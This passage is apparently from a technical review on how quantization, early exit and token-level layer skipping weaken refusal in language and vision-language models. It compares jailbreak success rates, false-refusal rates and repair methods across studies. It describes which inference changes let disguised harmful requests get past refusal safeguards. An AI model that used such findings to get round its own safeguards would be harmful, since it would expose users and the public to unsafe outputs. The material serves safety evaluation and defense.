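If only the size of the error mattered, the last three rows would affect refusal in the same way. The results below are shifts in compliance for the two models and settings where the real build had a significant effect.

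| | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| $W + E$ stored in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half dose | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shuffled and Gaussian errors shifted both models in both directions, and the average shifts were close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and larger amounts of the error had larger effects. Taken individually, neither reversed-error model differed significantly from its original model, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit builds. Random noise therefore cannot explain most of the shift in either model.

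It may explain part of Llama's. An effect that depends only on the size of the error would be the same for the real build and its mirror image, so averaging the two isolates it:

$$\frac{-10.3 + 3.7}{2} = -3.3 \text{ points}$$

That is about a third of the total, although the interval for this estimate reaches zero. Llama's three shuffled builds also averaged −4.8 points. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points even though the two formats' errors were nearly perpendicular. Llama may have its own tendency to become more cautious when its weights change.

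These controls show that the pattern of an error determines its effect, but not that rounding errors are worse than random ones. One Gaussian error raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, so a random error of this size can also change refusal noticeably. Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a shift, and six random errors are too few to tell whether the real rounding error is unusual. Each 4-bit build may be just one draw from a wide range of possible outcomes.

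The shuffled builds also bear on the idea that rounding disables refusal by damaging a few important neurons. Shuffling within groups keeps each matrix row's error values but changes their positions, so a neuron defined as a row receives the same total error as in the real build. If the amount of error on certain neurons determined the outcome, the shuffled builds should have shifted like the real one, but Qwen's did not. This may be why Kadadekar found no link between the error on safety-associated neurons and the loss of refusal. A small set of neurons could still be responsible if the effect depends on the direction in which rounding pushes their weights. Kaya's controls can't locate the effect because they apply to the whole model.

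### Likelihood and the refusal direction as predictors

A common way to check a quantized model is to measure how much less probability it assigns to a reference text than the original model does. Kaya used the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts as the reference. The half-dose build of Llama lost 0.005 nats per token on them, which raises perplexity, the usual way of reporting this loss, by about 0.5 percent. Hardly any engineer would reject a build for that, yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. No real format produces this build, but with real formats, too, the loss in likelihood can be out of line with the change in compliance. MXFP4 lowered the likelihood more than any other working format on Qwen2.5-3B, but left the model's prefilled compliance almost unchanged (−0.7 points).

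The number of bits per weight doesn't predict the effect any better. An mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 32 weights and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M both use 5.00 bits per weight. The first raised prefilled compliance by 4.1 points, while the second lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

Kaya also measured the refusal signal, as Kadadekar had proposed, by recording how far each model's activations lay along the refusal direction just before it continued or began its reply. In the prefilled test, the signal was weaker in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B than in the original (−0.80) and slightly stronger in the mirror image (+0.13), which fits the change in behaviour. But the signal fell nearly as much in one of the Gaussian builds (−0.66) and the MXFP4 build (−0.61), and neither became more compliant. In the jailbreak test, the 4-bit build's signal fell even further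 (−1.42), but its compliance did not rise.

Llama's signal predicted refusals no better. It grew slightly at 4 bits, which matched the model's greater caution, but shrank in the double-dose build, which was the most cautious of all. A weaker signal evidently isn't enough to predict that a build will refuse less.

The similarity between refusal directions is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that two estimates of the same direction differ by chance when they come from different prompts. With $n$ prompts of each kind and $d$ dimensions, and with $\rho$ for the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations divided by the typical spread in one dimension, the expected similarity between estimates from two halves of the prompts is:

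$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, $n = 89$, $d = 1{,}536$ and $\rho = 61.3$ give $\kappa = 218$ and an expected similarity of 0.982. Varshney compared the model's refusal direction before and after simulated 4-bit rounding and measured a similarity of 0.965. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had a higher similarity, 0.980, so rounding had rotated the direction by more than chance would explain. Varshney detected no rotation at 8 bits. A small but real change is therefore possible even when the similarity is above 0.97, as in Kadadekar's builds.

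### Reconciling the study with the audit

Kadadekar reported that an AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 22.7 percentage points lower than its baseline. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no detectable change in compliance (+1.0 point, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8). These results don't necessarily conflict, because almost everything except the starting model differed between the two studies.

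- **Build:** Kadadekar made the AWQ version with AutoAWQ, and Kaya used mlx-lm. AWQ scales the weights using calibration text, so two programs can produce different rounding errors under the same name.
- **Prompts:** Kadadekar's refusal test used AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful, while Kaya's AWQ result for Llama comes from disguised jailbreaks.
- **Scoring:** Kadadekar counted refusals, and Kaya's judge assessed whether a reply did what the prompt asked. A reply can fail to refuse and still contain nothing useful.

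Nobody has run both builds on the same prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The build is a credible candidate because errors of equal size had very different effects in Kaya's controls. The software used to run the models is another, since the audit apparently did not hold it constant. The two studies' results do agree for Q4_K_M, which changed judged refusal little in the audit and did not significantly shift either model that Kaya tested with it.

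### Whether quantized models still recognize danger

A quantized model that refuses less may no longer recognize harmful requests, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to quantized versions of the models. Some probes detected harmful prompts, and others distinguished XSTest's unsafe requests from its safe ones. Across 840 combinations of model, probe, layer and quantization method, the median fall in AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of the combinations, compared with 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on refusals affected XSTest probes far more than quantization did.

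AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if quantization lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same but fewer harmful prompts would pass a fixed threshold. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift reduced accuracy from 73.5 to 55.0 percent without changing AUC. If a model's own refusal mechanism works somewhat like a threshold, it could fail while the probe still ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

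Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, developed a test of recognition that needs no trained probe. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and estimate which words each layer makes available for the reply. The estimate uses a matrix $J_l$, which approximates how a small change in layer $l$ carries through to the final layer. For each prompt $p$, they take the 100 highest-ranked tokens in every layer and count those on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". With $T(p)$ for the total, their measure is:

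$$\mathrm{SafetyAUC} = P\left[\,T(p_{\mathrm{harmful}}) > T(p_{\mathrm{harmless}})\,\right]$$

The harmless prompts contain alarming words, so a model can't score well by reacting to vocabulary alone. For five of the six models, the table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, as judged by a grading model.

| | SafetyAUC, 16 bits | SafetyAUC, 4 bits | Harmful, 16 bits | Harmful, 4 bits |
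|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Rounding to 4 bits noticeably weakened recognition only in the smallest model. At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in any model. In three Qwen models, 4-bit rounding also made words of compliance relatively more common on harmful prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this shift the main vulnerability of quantized models, but none of the six models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits.

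The last row suggests that SafetyAUC partly measures how readily a model refuses. The word list includes "cannot" and "apologize", and removing the refusal direction lowered the score almost to chance. Other researchers have found that models can still represent harm after their refusal signal is suppressed, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model no longer represents harm.

The evidence suggests that recognition mostly survives 4-bit rounding. The evidence is weaker for builds that have lost refusals, because the models in *Silent Alarm* did not lose them and Duan measured how well the probes worked, not how the models replied. Applying Duan's probes to the audit's failed AWQ and GPTQ builds would test directly whether recognition survives in such builds.

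### Comparing a build with its original

No shortcut predicted which builds would shift, so an engineer has to test each one against the model it came from. Both should answer the same harmful and harmless prompts in the same program, with the same conversation format and settings. An 8-bit build run in the same software is a useful second comparison because its rates should stay close to the original model's. If they shift too, something other than 4-bit rounding is probably responsible.

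The test also needs enough prompts. When the shift is small, its standard error is approximately:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{n}}$$

With churn of 18 percent, 100 prompts give a 95 percent margin of about ±8 points, which is too wide to reliably detect the 6.2-point shift the judge measured in Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya's 562 prompts reduce the margin to ±3.5 points, and about 770 prompts would reduce it to ±3.

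## Early exit from the image encoder in vision-language models

Pruning and quantization change a model's weights. Skipping layers can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, even though its weights stay the same. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) report this in *Layer-wise Alignment* for models that accept images as well as text. The layers they skipped process only the image, although the harmful request was in the text.

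### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5, the main model in the study, has three parts. An image encoder with 24 transformer layers turns the picture into feature vectors. A small network called the projection converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for tokens. The language model, the 32-layer Vicuna 7B, reads them together with the user's text and writes the answer $y$. With $e_l$ for the image features after encoder layer $l$, $P$ for the projection, $e_T$ for the text and $\pi$ for the language model:

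$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid P(e_l),\, e_T)$$

LLaVA-1.5 was trained on features from the second-to-last encoder layer, so $l$ is normally 23. Every encoder layer produces vectors of the same size, so the projection also accepts features from layer 10 or 18. The language model still runs all of its layers, including any safety-critical parameters they contain, so missing parameters in the language model can't explain a failure to refuse.

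Bachu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, its successor LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They paired harmful requests with unrelated, harmless images such as a city skyline. One test set combined ten AdvBench requests with ten images, another paired AdvBench requests with photographs from MS-COCO, and a third came from a published set of red-team requests. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. Three volunteers also rated 200 answers each without knowing which exit had produced them.

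### Unsafe answers by exit layer

The table shows average results for LLaVA-1.5 before any repair. Visual accuracy is the score on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs.

| | Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 16 | Layers 17 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, ten requests, Llama Guard | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe, ten requests, volunteers | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Unsafe, AdvBench with photographs, Llama Guard | 83.3% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
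| Unsafe, AdvBench with photographs, volunteers | 39.7% | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| Unsafe, red-team requests, Llama Guard | 53.8% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| Visual accuracy | 24.8% | 47.3% | 74.1% |

Llama Guard labelled the most answers unsafe at the earliest exits, where the volunteers labelled the fewest. The volunteers' ratings are probably more accurate, because the earliest exits sometimes produced incomplete or incoherent text, and Llama Guard once labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. The paper treats the human ratings as confirmation because both methods show improvement after the repair, but it doesn't discuss their disagreement about which exits are worst. The human rates are also imprecise, since each would be based on only about 17 answers if the 200 answers were split evenly across the two test sets, the three groups of layers, and the models before and after repair.

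Visual accuracy was only 47.3 percent at the middle exits and 24.8 percent at the early ones, too low for a model that has to understand images. The late exits are a more realistic concern because they kept an average accuracy of 74.1 percent, while the volunteers rated about two thirds of their answers harmful. However, the late group includes layer 23, the normal setting, and the tables give no separate unsafe-response rate for it, so they don't show exactly how much harm an early exit adds. In the study's example answers, though, LLaVA-NeXT refused a request in its normal setting but answered it fluently with features from layer 10 or 11.

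The paper's plots for the other two models show rates that vary irregularly with depth, so there is no obvious safe cut-off. The automatic measures also differ on which exits are worst. A reward model trained on human preferences rated LLaVA-1.5's earliest exits as the least harmful, as the volunteers did. The third measure, a toxicity score, was 42 for a polite refusal that repeated the harmful request and 1.7 for a bare "I'm sorry", so it partly measures vocabulary.

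### Unfamiliar features or worse features

Bachu and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap in training. The language model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests while receiving features from only one encoder layer. Features from another layer produce combinations of image and text unlike any in its training, so the model may not refuse harmful requests when it receives them. A simpler explanation is that intermediate features carry less information, so the model makes more mistakes of every kind, including unsafe answers.

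The fluent harmful answers count against the simpler explanation that the model has a poor view of the image. A poor view should make the model misdescribe the image, but the requests in these tests did not depend on the image. The volunteers also found harmful answers least often at the earliest exits, where visual accuracy was lowest. This is weaker evidence, because a model that writes incoherent text can't give usable harmful instructions.

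Better evidence comes from the repair. After the model was trained with middle-layer features, the volunteers' unsafe-response rate on the ten requests fell from 55.1 to 20.0 percent, while visual accuracy stayed at about 47 percent. So the model could refuse despite poor image features once it had trained on them. But additional safety training might have reduced harmful answers whatever their cause. The paper doesn't report a control that gives the model the same training with layer 23 features and then tests it at the other exits. It also doesn't measure how far each layer's features lie from the familiar ones. The authors' explanation is the more likely of the two, but the experiments don't rule out the other.

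The paper also describes harmful information as unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers, which is hard to reconcile with the images being harmless. The encoder's features more likely disturb a decision the language model makes about the text.

### Training with features from the exit layer

The repair, layer-wise Clip-PPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers harmful requests paired with harmless images, and a reward model scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only small added matrices in the language model change, while the encoder and projection stay frozen. The one difference from standard Clip-PPO is that the image features come from the chosen exit layer $l$:

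$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(-KA,\; -\mathrm{clip}(K,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right], \qquad K = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}$$

$A$ measures how much better an answer scored than expected, and $K$ measures how much more likely the update has made it. Suppose a refusal has $A = 1$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The loss falls until the refusal is 1.2 times as likely as before, then stays at −1.2, so there is no benefit to pushing the model further in one update. The reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

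The team trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 2,000 red-team requests. Averaged over the three groups of layers, the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe fell from 50.6 to 10.5 percent on held-out requests of the same type. It fell less on the other two test sets, from 64.6 to 38.0 percent on the ten requests and from 62.7 to 42.4 percent on AdvBench with photographs. The late exits improved most, and the share of their responses to the ten requests that volunteers judged unsafe fell from 66.0 to 12.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers was less effective, and Llama Guard still classified 55.1 percent of responses to the ten requests as unsafe.

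The measured side effects were small. Visual accuracy changed by less than one point in every group, and the average false-refusal rate on 150 harmless XSTest prompts fell from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. But some of the repaired answers were evasions such as "I'm not sure what you're asking", which count as safe without showing that the model detected the harm.

The main limitation is that the method treats one layer at a time. The paper extends a standard proof that such training can steadily increase the expected reward at any chosen layer, but the proof doesn't cover the effect on other layers. A system that chooses its exit for each image would need separate training for every possible exit, or a method that handles several at once. Bachu and colleagues leave that to future work and warn that training on all layers together might weaken the protection at each one.

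### Early exit inside a language model

In a text-only model, early exit skips layers of the language model itself. This can leave out parameters that refusal depends on, as well as giving the output head unfamiliar activations. The usual design makes a provisional prediction after each layer and stops once confidence in it passes a threshold, but later layers can still change the prediction. In a coding example from Elhoushi and colleagues, one token's prediction was already correct at layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then changed back. If a refusal becomes more likely than a compliant opening only in the late layers, a model that stops earlier would begin to comply.

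LayerSkip, their method, trains a model to make better early predictions. It adds a prediction loss for intermediate layers, all of which share the final output head, and randomly omits layers during training. In a model with $L$ layers numbered from zero, the probability of omitting layer $l$ in their fine-tuning runs is:

$$p_l = p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

In a 32-layer model with a maximum omission rate of 10 percent, training never omits the first layer, omits layer 16 about 4.3 percent of the time and omits the last layer 10 percent of the time. This makes early exit more accurate, but exiting halfway still lowers accuracy considerably. Llama 2 7B answered 58.5 percent of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly at full depth and 0.6 percent when it exited after 16 layers. LayerSkip raised accuracy after 16 layers to 11.8 percent.

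The team therefore also used the early layers to draft several tokens, which the remaining layers check together. The model keeps the drafts up to the first disagreement and replaces the rejected token with its full-depth choice. If it always selects the most probable token, the final text, including any refusal, is the same as without drafting. Drafting made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. LayerSkip's training could still weaken refusal at full depth, which the team's benchmarks don't measure.

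Stopping early without such checks or special training saves little in most recent models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an ideal rule that uses the final layer's output in advance. For each token, the model exits at the first layer whose output scores are similar enough to the final ones. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most 5 points of accuracy.

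| | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B is a clear exception to the decline. Larger models also tended to be better suited to early exit, while instruction tuning made Qwen3 4B less suitable. The paper presents these savings as an upper bound, but it applies only to exit rules based on similarity. An ideal rule that exits once the top-ranked token matches the final choice could save more, judging by the 26 percent in Elhoushi and colleagues' coding example. For most current models, early exit will probably be practical only after extra training, so the models to test for refusal are those with trained exits.

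### Refusal at different depths of a text model

A few studies have measured harmful answers at different depths of text-only models. *Who's asking?* (2024) reports that text decoded from early layers often contained harmful information even when the full model refused, and concludes that safeguards act in later layers. Models seem to recognize harmful prompts sooner than that. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the early- and middle-layer activations of jailbreak prompts were closer to those of harmful prompts than to those of harmless ones.

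Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, found fewer harmful answers at early exits. They kept Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B frozen and trained a small added block at each of three exits to imitate the full model's predictions on general text. They then optimized adversarial suffixes against each exit for 50 requests from each of two sets. The results for Llama 3 were:

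| Exit after layer | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, AdvBench | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 2% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| 21 | 12% | 12% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| 32 (full model) | 28% | 28% | 62.1% | 79.2% |

The exit at layer 15 scored close to chance on MMLU, so its low attack success rates may reflect a lack of ability. The exits at layers 18 and 21 matched the full model on MMLU but not on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense text completion. Exit depth mattered less in Llama 2, where the rates were 36 to 44 percent on HarmBench and 46 to 54 percent on AdvBench. Suffixes were harder to optimize against early exits, so the attacks were weaker there. Because the paper tests only one attack and doesn't report results for plain harmful requests or false refusals, it provides little evidence about refusal itself. It also doesn't make clear whether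 the models were chat versions.

Looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times, offer a more direct test because the output head can be applied after any pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models and found that they became safer with more passes. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) covers five looped models and makes the converse claim in its title.

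Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found a less regular pattern. They gave Ouro 1.4B preference training for safety only at its fourth and last pass, then compared the result with SafeBridge, their own method, which trains passes two to four together and gives each pass some separate parameters. The unsafe-response rates are for plain harmful requests, and the false-refusal rates come from XSTest.

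| Passes | Unsafe, last pass trained | False refusals, last pass trained | Unsafe, SafeBridge | False refusals, SafeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 3.6% | 15.0% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 63.2% | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

When safety training covered only the last pass, stopping after two passes made the model refuse far more often, including most harmless requests. An exit that safety training did not cover can therefore make a model refuse too much as well as comply too much. SafeBridge made the last three passes much safer, but the model still refused half of the harmless requests when stopped after two passes. Averaging the preference loss over all four passes worked no better than training only the last one, so extending a layer-wise repair to several exits may take more than adding those exits to the training objective.

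None of these studies tests confidence-based exit, where each token can stop at a different layer, on plain harmful requests. *SafeDepth* comes closest, with a router that skips layers in Llama 3 8B separately for each token.

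## Token-level layer skipping in Llama 3 8B

A router can send one token through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and the next through only 20. The model's own weights stay the same, so if it stops refusing harmful requests, the cause must be the tokens' paths or the small components added for skipping. Li and Harris compared several such systems with their base models. They then restored skipped layers in one system to find out which layers mattered and when.

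### How FlexiDepth and DiffSkip choose layers

FlexiDepth, which Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, always runs the first 16 layers and adds a router and an adapter to each of the last 16. The router reads a token's vector $x$ as it arrives at the layer and returns a gate $g$ between 0 and 1. A fixed threshold $\tau$ then decides the path. Leaving out normalization steps, the layer's output is:

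$$x' = \begin{cases} a + g\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(a), \quad a = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x) & \text{if } g > \tau \\ x + (1-g)\,\mathrm{Adapter}(x) & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A token with a gate of 0.9 runs through the layer and receives 90 percent of the feed-forward block's contribution. A token with a gate of 0.3 skips both blocks and receives 70 percent of the adapter's output. The adapter is a feed-forward block with one sixteenth of the usual hidden units, and it approximates what the layer would have added. Without adapters, FlexiDepth kept only 28 percent of the original model's benchmark performance.

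Skipping a layer for one token can also affect later tokens. Each layer normally computes and stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. FlexiDepth computes these vectors even for tokens that skip the layer, so later tokens can still attend to them. When Luo and colleagues left out the skipped tokens' keys and values, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 65.7 to 36.6 percent.

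Training changes only the routers and adapters. With $g_t^l$ for the gate of token $t$ at layer $l$, and $T$ for the number of tokens, the loss adds a penalty for using layers to the usual next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{next\ token}} + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{l} g_t^l\right)^2$$

The penalty is the square of the number of routed layers a token uses, so dropping one layer reduces it by 31 for a token that uses 16 but by only 15 for a token that uses 8. The training text is Tulu-v2, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the loss has no term for refusal. The trained model used an average of 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and 30 to continue one.

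*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) lets tokens skip only feed-forward blocks, again in the second half of the model. Attention always runs, and the router's input is the change that attention has just made to the token's vector. In most layers of Llama 3 8B, this change points in a similar direction to the one the feed-forward block would make, so the router can estimate the block's effect without running it. The penalty is lighter for tokens that are hard to predict.

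Both methods reduce arithmetic, but neither has yet made generation faster on ordinary GPUs. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that a version of FlexiDepth running 89 percent of the layers on average took 1.9 percent longer per token than running all of them.

### More unsafe answers at nearly the same benchmark scores

Li and Harris gave the same prompts to the original chat model and to both layer-skipping versions, and a judge model scored the complete answers.

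| | All 32 layers | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% |
| Unsafe, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% |
| Unsafe, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5% | 41.0% | 34.5% |
| Unsafe, HarmBench | 3.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Unsafe, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| False refusals, WildJailbreak look-alikes | 21.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
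| False refusals, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 63.3% |

FlexiDepth lost only 1.4 points on MMLU, but its unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was five times the original model's. An engineer who checked only capability benchmarks would probably have accepted it. The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a test of 96 prompts, in which the original model gave 8 unsafe responses and FlexiDepth gave 40. On those counts, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 4 to 16 percent for the original and 32 to 52 percent for FlexiDepth, so the increase is much too large to be due to chance. The increases were even larger on the other two sets of jailbreaks.

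Plain requests were much less affected. On StrongREJECT, the original model gave one unsafe answer out of 313 and FlexiDepth gave five, so a test that used only StrongREJECT would have missed nearly all of the damage. The increase on plain HarmBench requests was larger, from 6 to 19 out of 159. This pattern resembles the damage from light pruning, which in several earlier experiments appeared mainly when a request included an adversarial suffix.

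Part of the change is a general shift towards complying with prompts that look like jailbreaks, since FlexiDepth also refused far fewer of the harmless look-alikes. But skipping layers also made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts answered safely minus the share of look-alikes refused was about 70 points for the original model and 53 for FlexiDepth. On XSTest's plainly worded requests, FlexiDepth refused more harmless prompts than the original did.

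The DiffSkip figures are harder to interpret because 92 percent of its WildJailbreak answers got stuck in a loop. DiffSkip also looped on 95 percent of GSM8K problems but still solved 63 percent of them, so the repetition may often begin only after a complete answer.

### Router-Tuning on Qwen2.5 7B

*Router-Tuning* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) seems to offer an even stronger case. It trains only a single-layer router, without an adapter, so a skipped block contributes nothing. The router can control attention blocks, feed-forward blocks or whole layers, and Li and Harris tested all three versions on Qwen2.5 7B. The version for feed-forward blocks answered 42.1 percent of plain HarmBench requests unsafely, compared with 4.4 percent for the original model, yet it scored slightly higher on GSM8K (73.5 against 70.7 percent). The version for whole layers answered 81.1 percent of the HarmBench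 requests unsafely.

However, it is doubtful that skipping caused this. On WildJailbreak, the feed-forward version's answers averaged 636 tokens, compared with 635 for the original, but used 1.8 percent more computation. Either it skipped almost nothing, or the software computed the skipped blocks and discarded the results. Its scores also rose by 6 points on HellaSwag and 7 on WinoGrande, whereas skipping feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 8B lowered those scores by about 19 and 7 points in tests by He and colleagues. The Qwen versions may have received further fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal by itself. Running them with every block switched on would show whether skipping was the cause, but the paper reports that control only for FlexiDepth.

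### Running the skipped layers again

FlexiDepth's routers select which layers to run in both prefill (processing the prompt) and decoding (generating the answer). Li and Harris forced one trained copy to run every layer in prefill, in decoding or in both, without changing any weights.

| Prefill | Decoding | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
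| Skips layers | Skips layers | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| All layers | Skips layers | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Skips layers | All layers | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| All layers | All layers | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The last row shows that skipping caused the unsafe answers. When every layer runs in both phases, no adapter contributes, so the model is almost the original Llama. Its unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was 7.6 percent, close to the original's 8.3 percent. If FlexiDepth's training had damaged refusal in some other way, running all the layers would not have repaired it. The match isn't exact, perhaps because FlexiDepth multiplies each feed-forward contribution by its gate even when the layer runs.

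Skipping a layer, though, both removes the block's own contribution and substitutes an adapter's output. The adapters were trained on ordinary instructions, which can itself make a model more compliant. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, so it can't show that the skipped blocks contain parameters that refusal specifically depends on.

The WildJailbreak column also mixes two sets of prompts. The first row's percentage is consistent with the 96 prompts of the main test, while the other three are consistent with 250 prompts and impossible with 96. Those three rows can be compared with each other, and the gap between 36.4 and 7.6 percent is far too large to be chance. The exact improvement over the first row is less certain.

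Running all layers in prefill prevented most of the unsafe answers, while doing so in decoding prevented few. This would be expected because the last step of prefill produces the first token of the answer, so running all layers in decoding can't change that token. If refusal depends largely on the opening words, skipping layers in prefill has already caused most of the harm when decoding begins. Later tokens also attend to keys and values that the shortened prefill has altered.

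False refusals show the opposite pattern. Skipping layers in decoding raised them from 4.8 to 12.0 percent when prefill skipped layers too, and from 7.2 to 27.6 percent when prefill ran in full. In the second comparison, both versions process the prompt identically, so they begin each answer with the same token if the model always picks the most probable one, as it did in the paper's measurements of computation. In that case, the additional refusals must arise after the first token. Perhaps an opening such as "I" can lead to either help or a refusal, and skipping layers in decoding makes the refusal more likely.

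With full-depth prefill alone, the model's unsafe-response rate was 9.6 percent, nearly as low as the original's, but it refused more than a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts. Both rates came close to the original's only when all layers ran during both prefill and decoding, which eliminates the savings from skipping layers.

### Restoring a single layer

To test whether any additional computation would help, Li and Harris restored one layer at a time, from 17 to 32, while the routers continued to choose the others. The model gave unsafe responses to 50.0 percent of these prompts before the intervention. These are the results of restoring a layer in prefill only:

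| Layer restored in prefill | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 prevented more than half of the unsafe answers. Restoring layer 32 prevented none, and restoring some layers raised the rate of unsafe answers. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding had no effect.

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts, in which skipping layer 18 or layer 20 changed a net nine answers and skipping layer 23 changed a net one. If exactly nine answers changed and all became safe, random changes would produce such a one-sided result for a given layer 0.4 percent of the time. Across 16 layers, this would happen by chance for at least one layer about 6 percent of the time. It is plausible that the location of the skipped layer matters, especially because two nearby layers had the same effect,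 but ranking the layers exactly would need a larger test.

Layers 18 and 20 are well above the safety layers that earlier work found in Llama 3 8B (layers 6 to 12). The findings are compatible because FlexiDepth always runs layers 6 to 12, so the experiment could find safety-relevant layers only among those the model skips. The experiment also shows that running every layer in the lower half of the model is not enough to preserve refusal of disguised requests.

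### Recognizing a harmful request and answering it

Skipping could prevent the model from recognizing harm or from acting on that recognition. Li and Harris trained a probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The layer 16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946.

FlexiDepth's routers control only layers 17 to 32, so the activations that leave layer 16 during prefill are the same as in the original model and carry the same information about harm. The failures must therefore arise after layer 16. Because FlexiDepth never skips the first 16 layers, this result doesn't show whether skipping them would damage recognition of harm.

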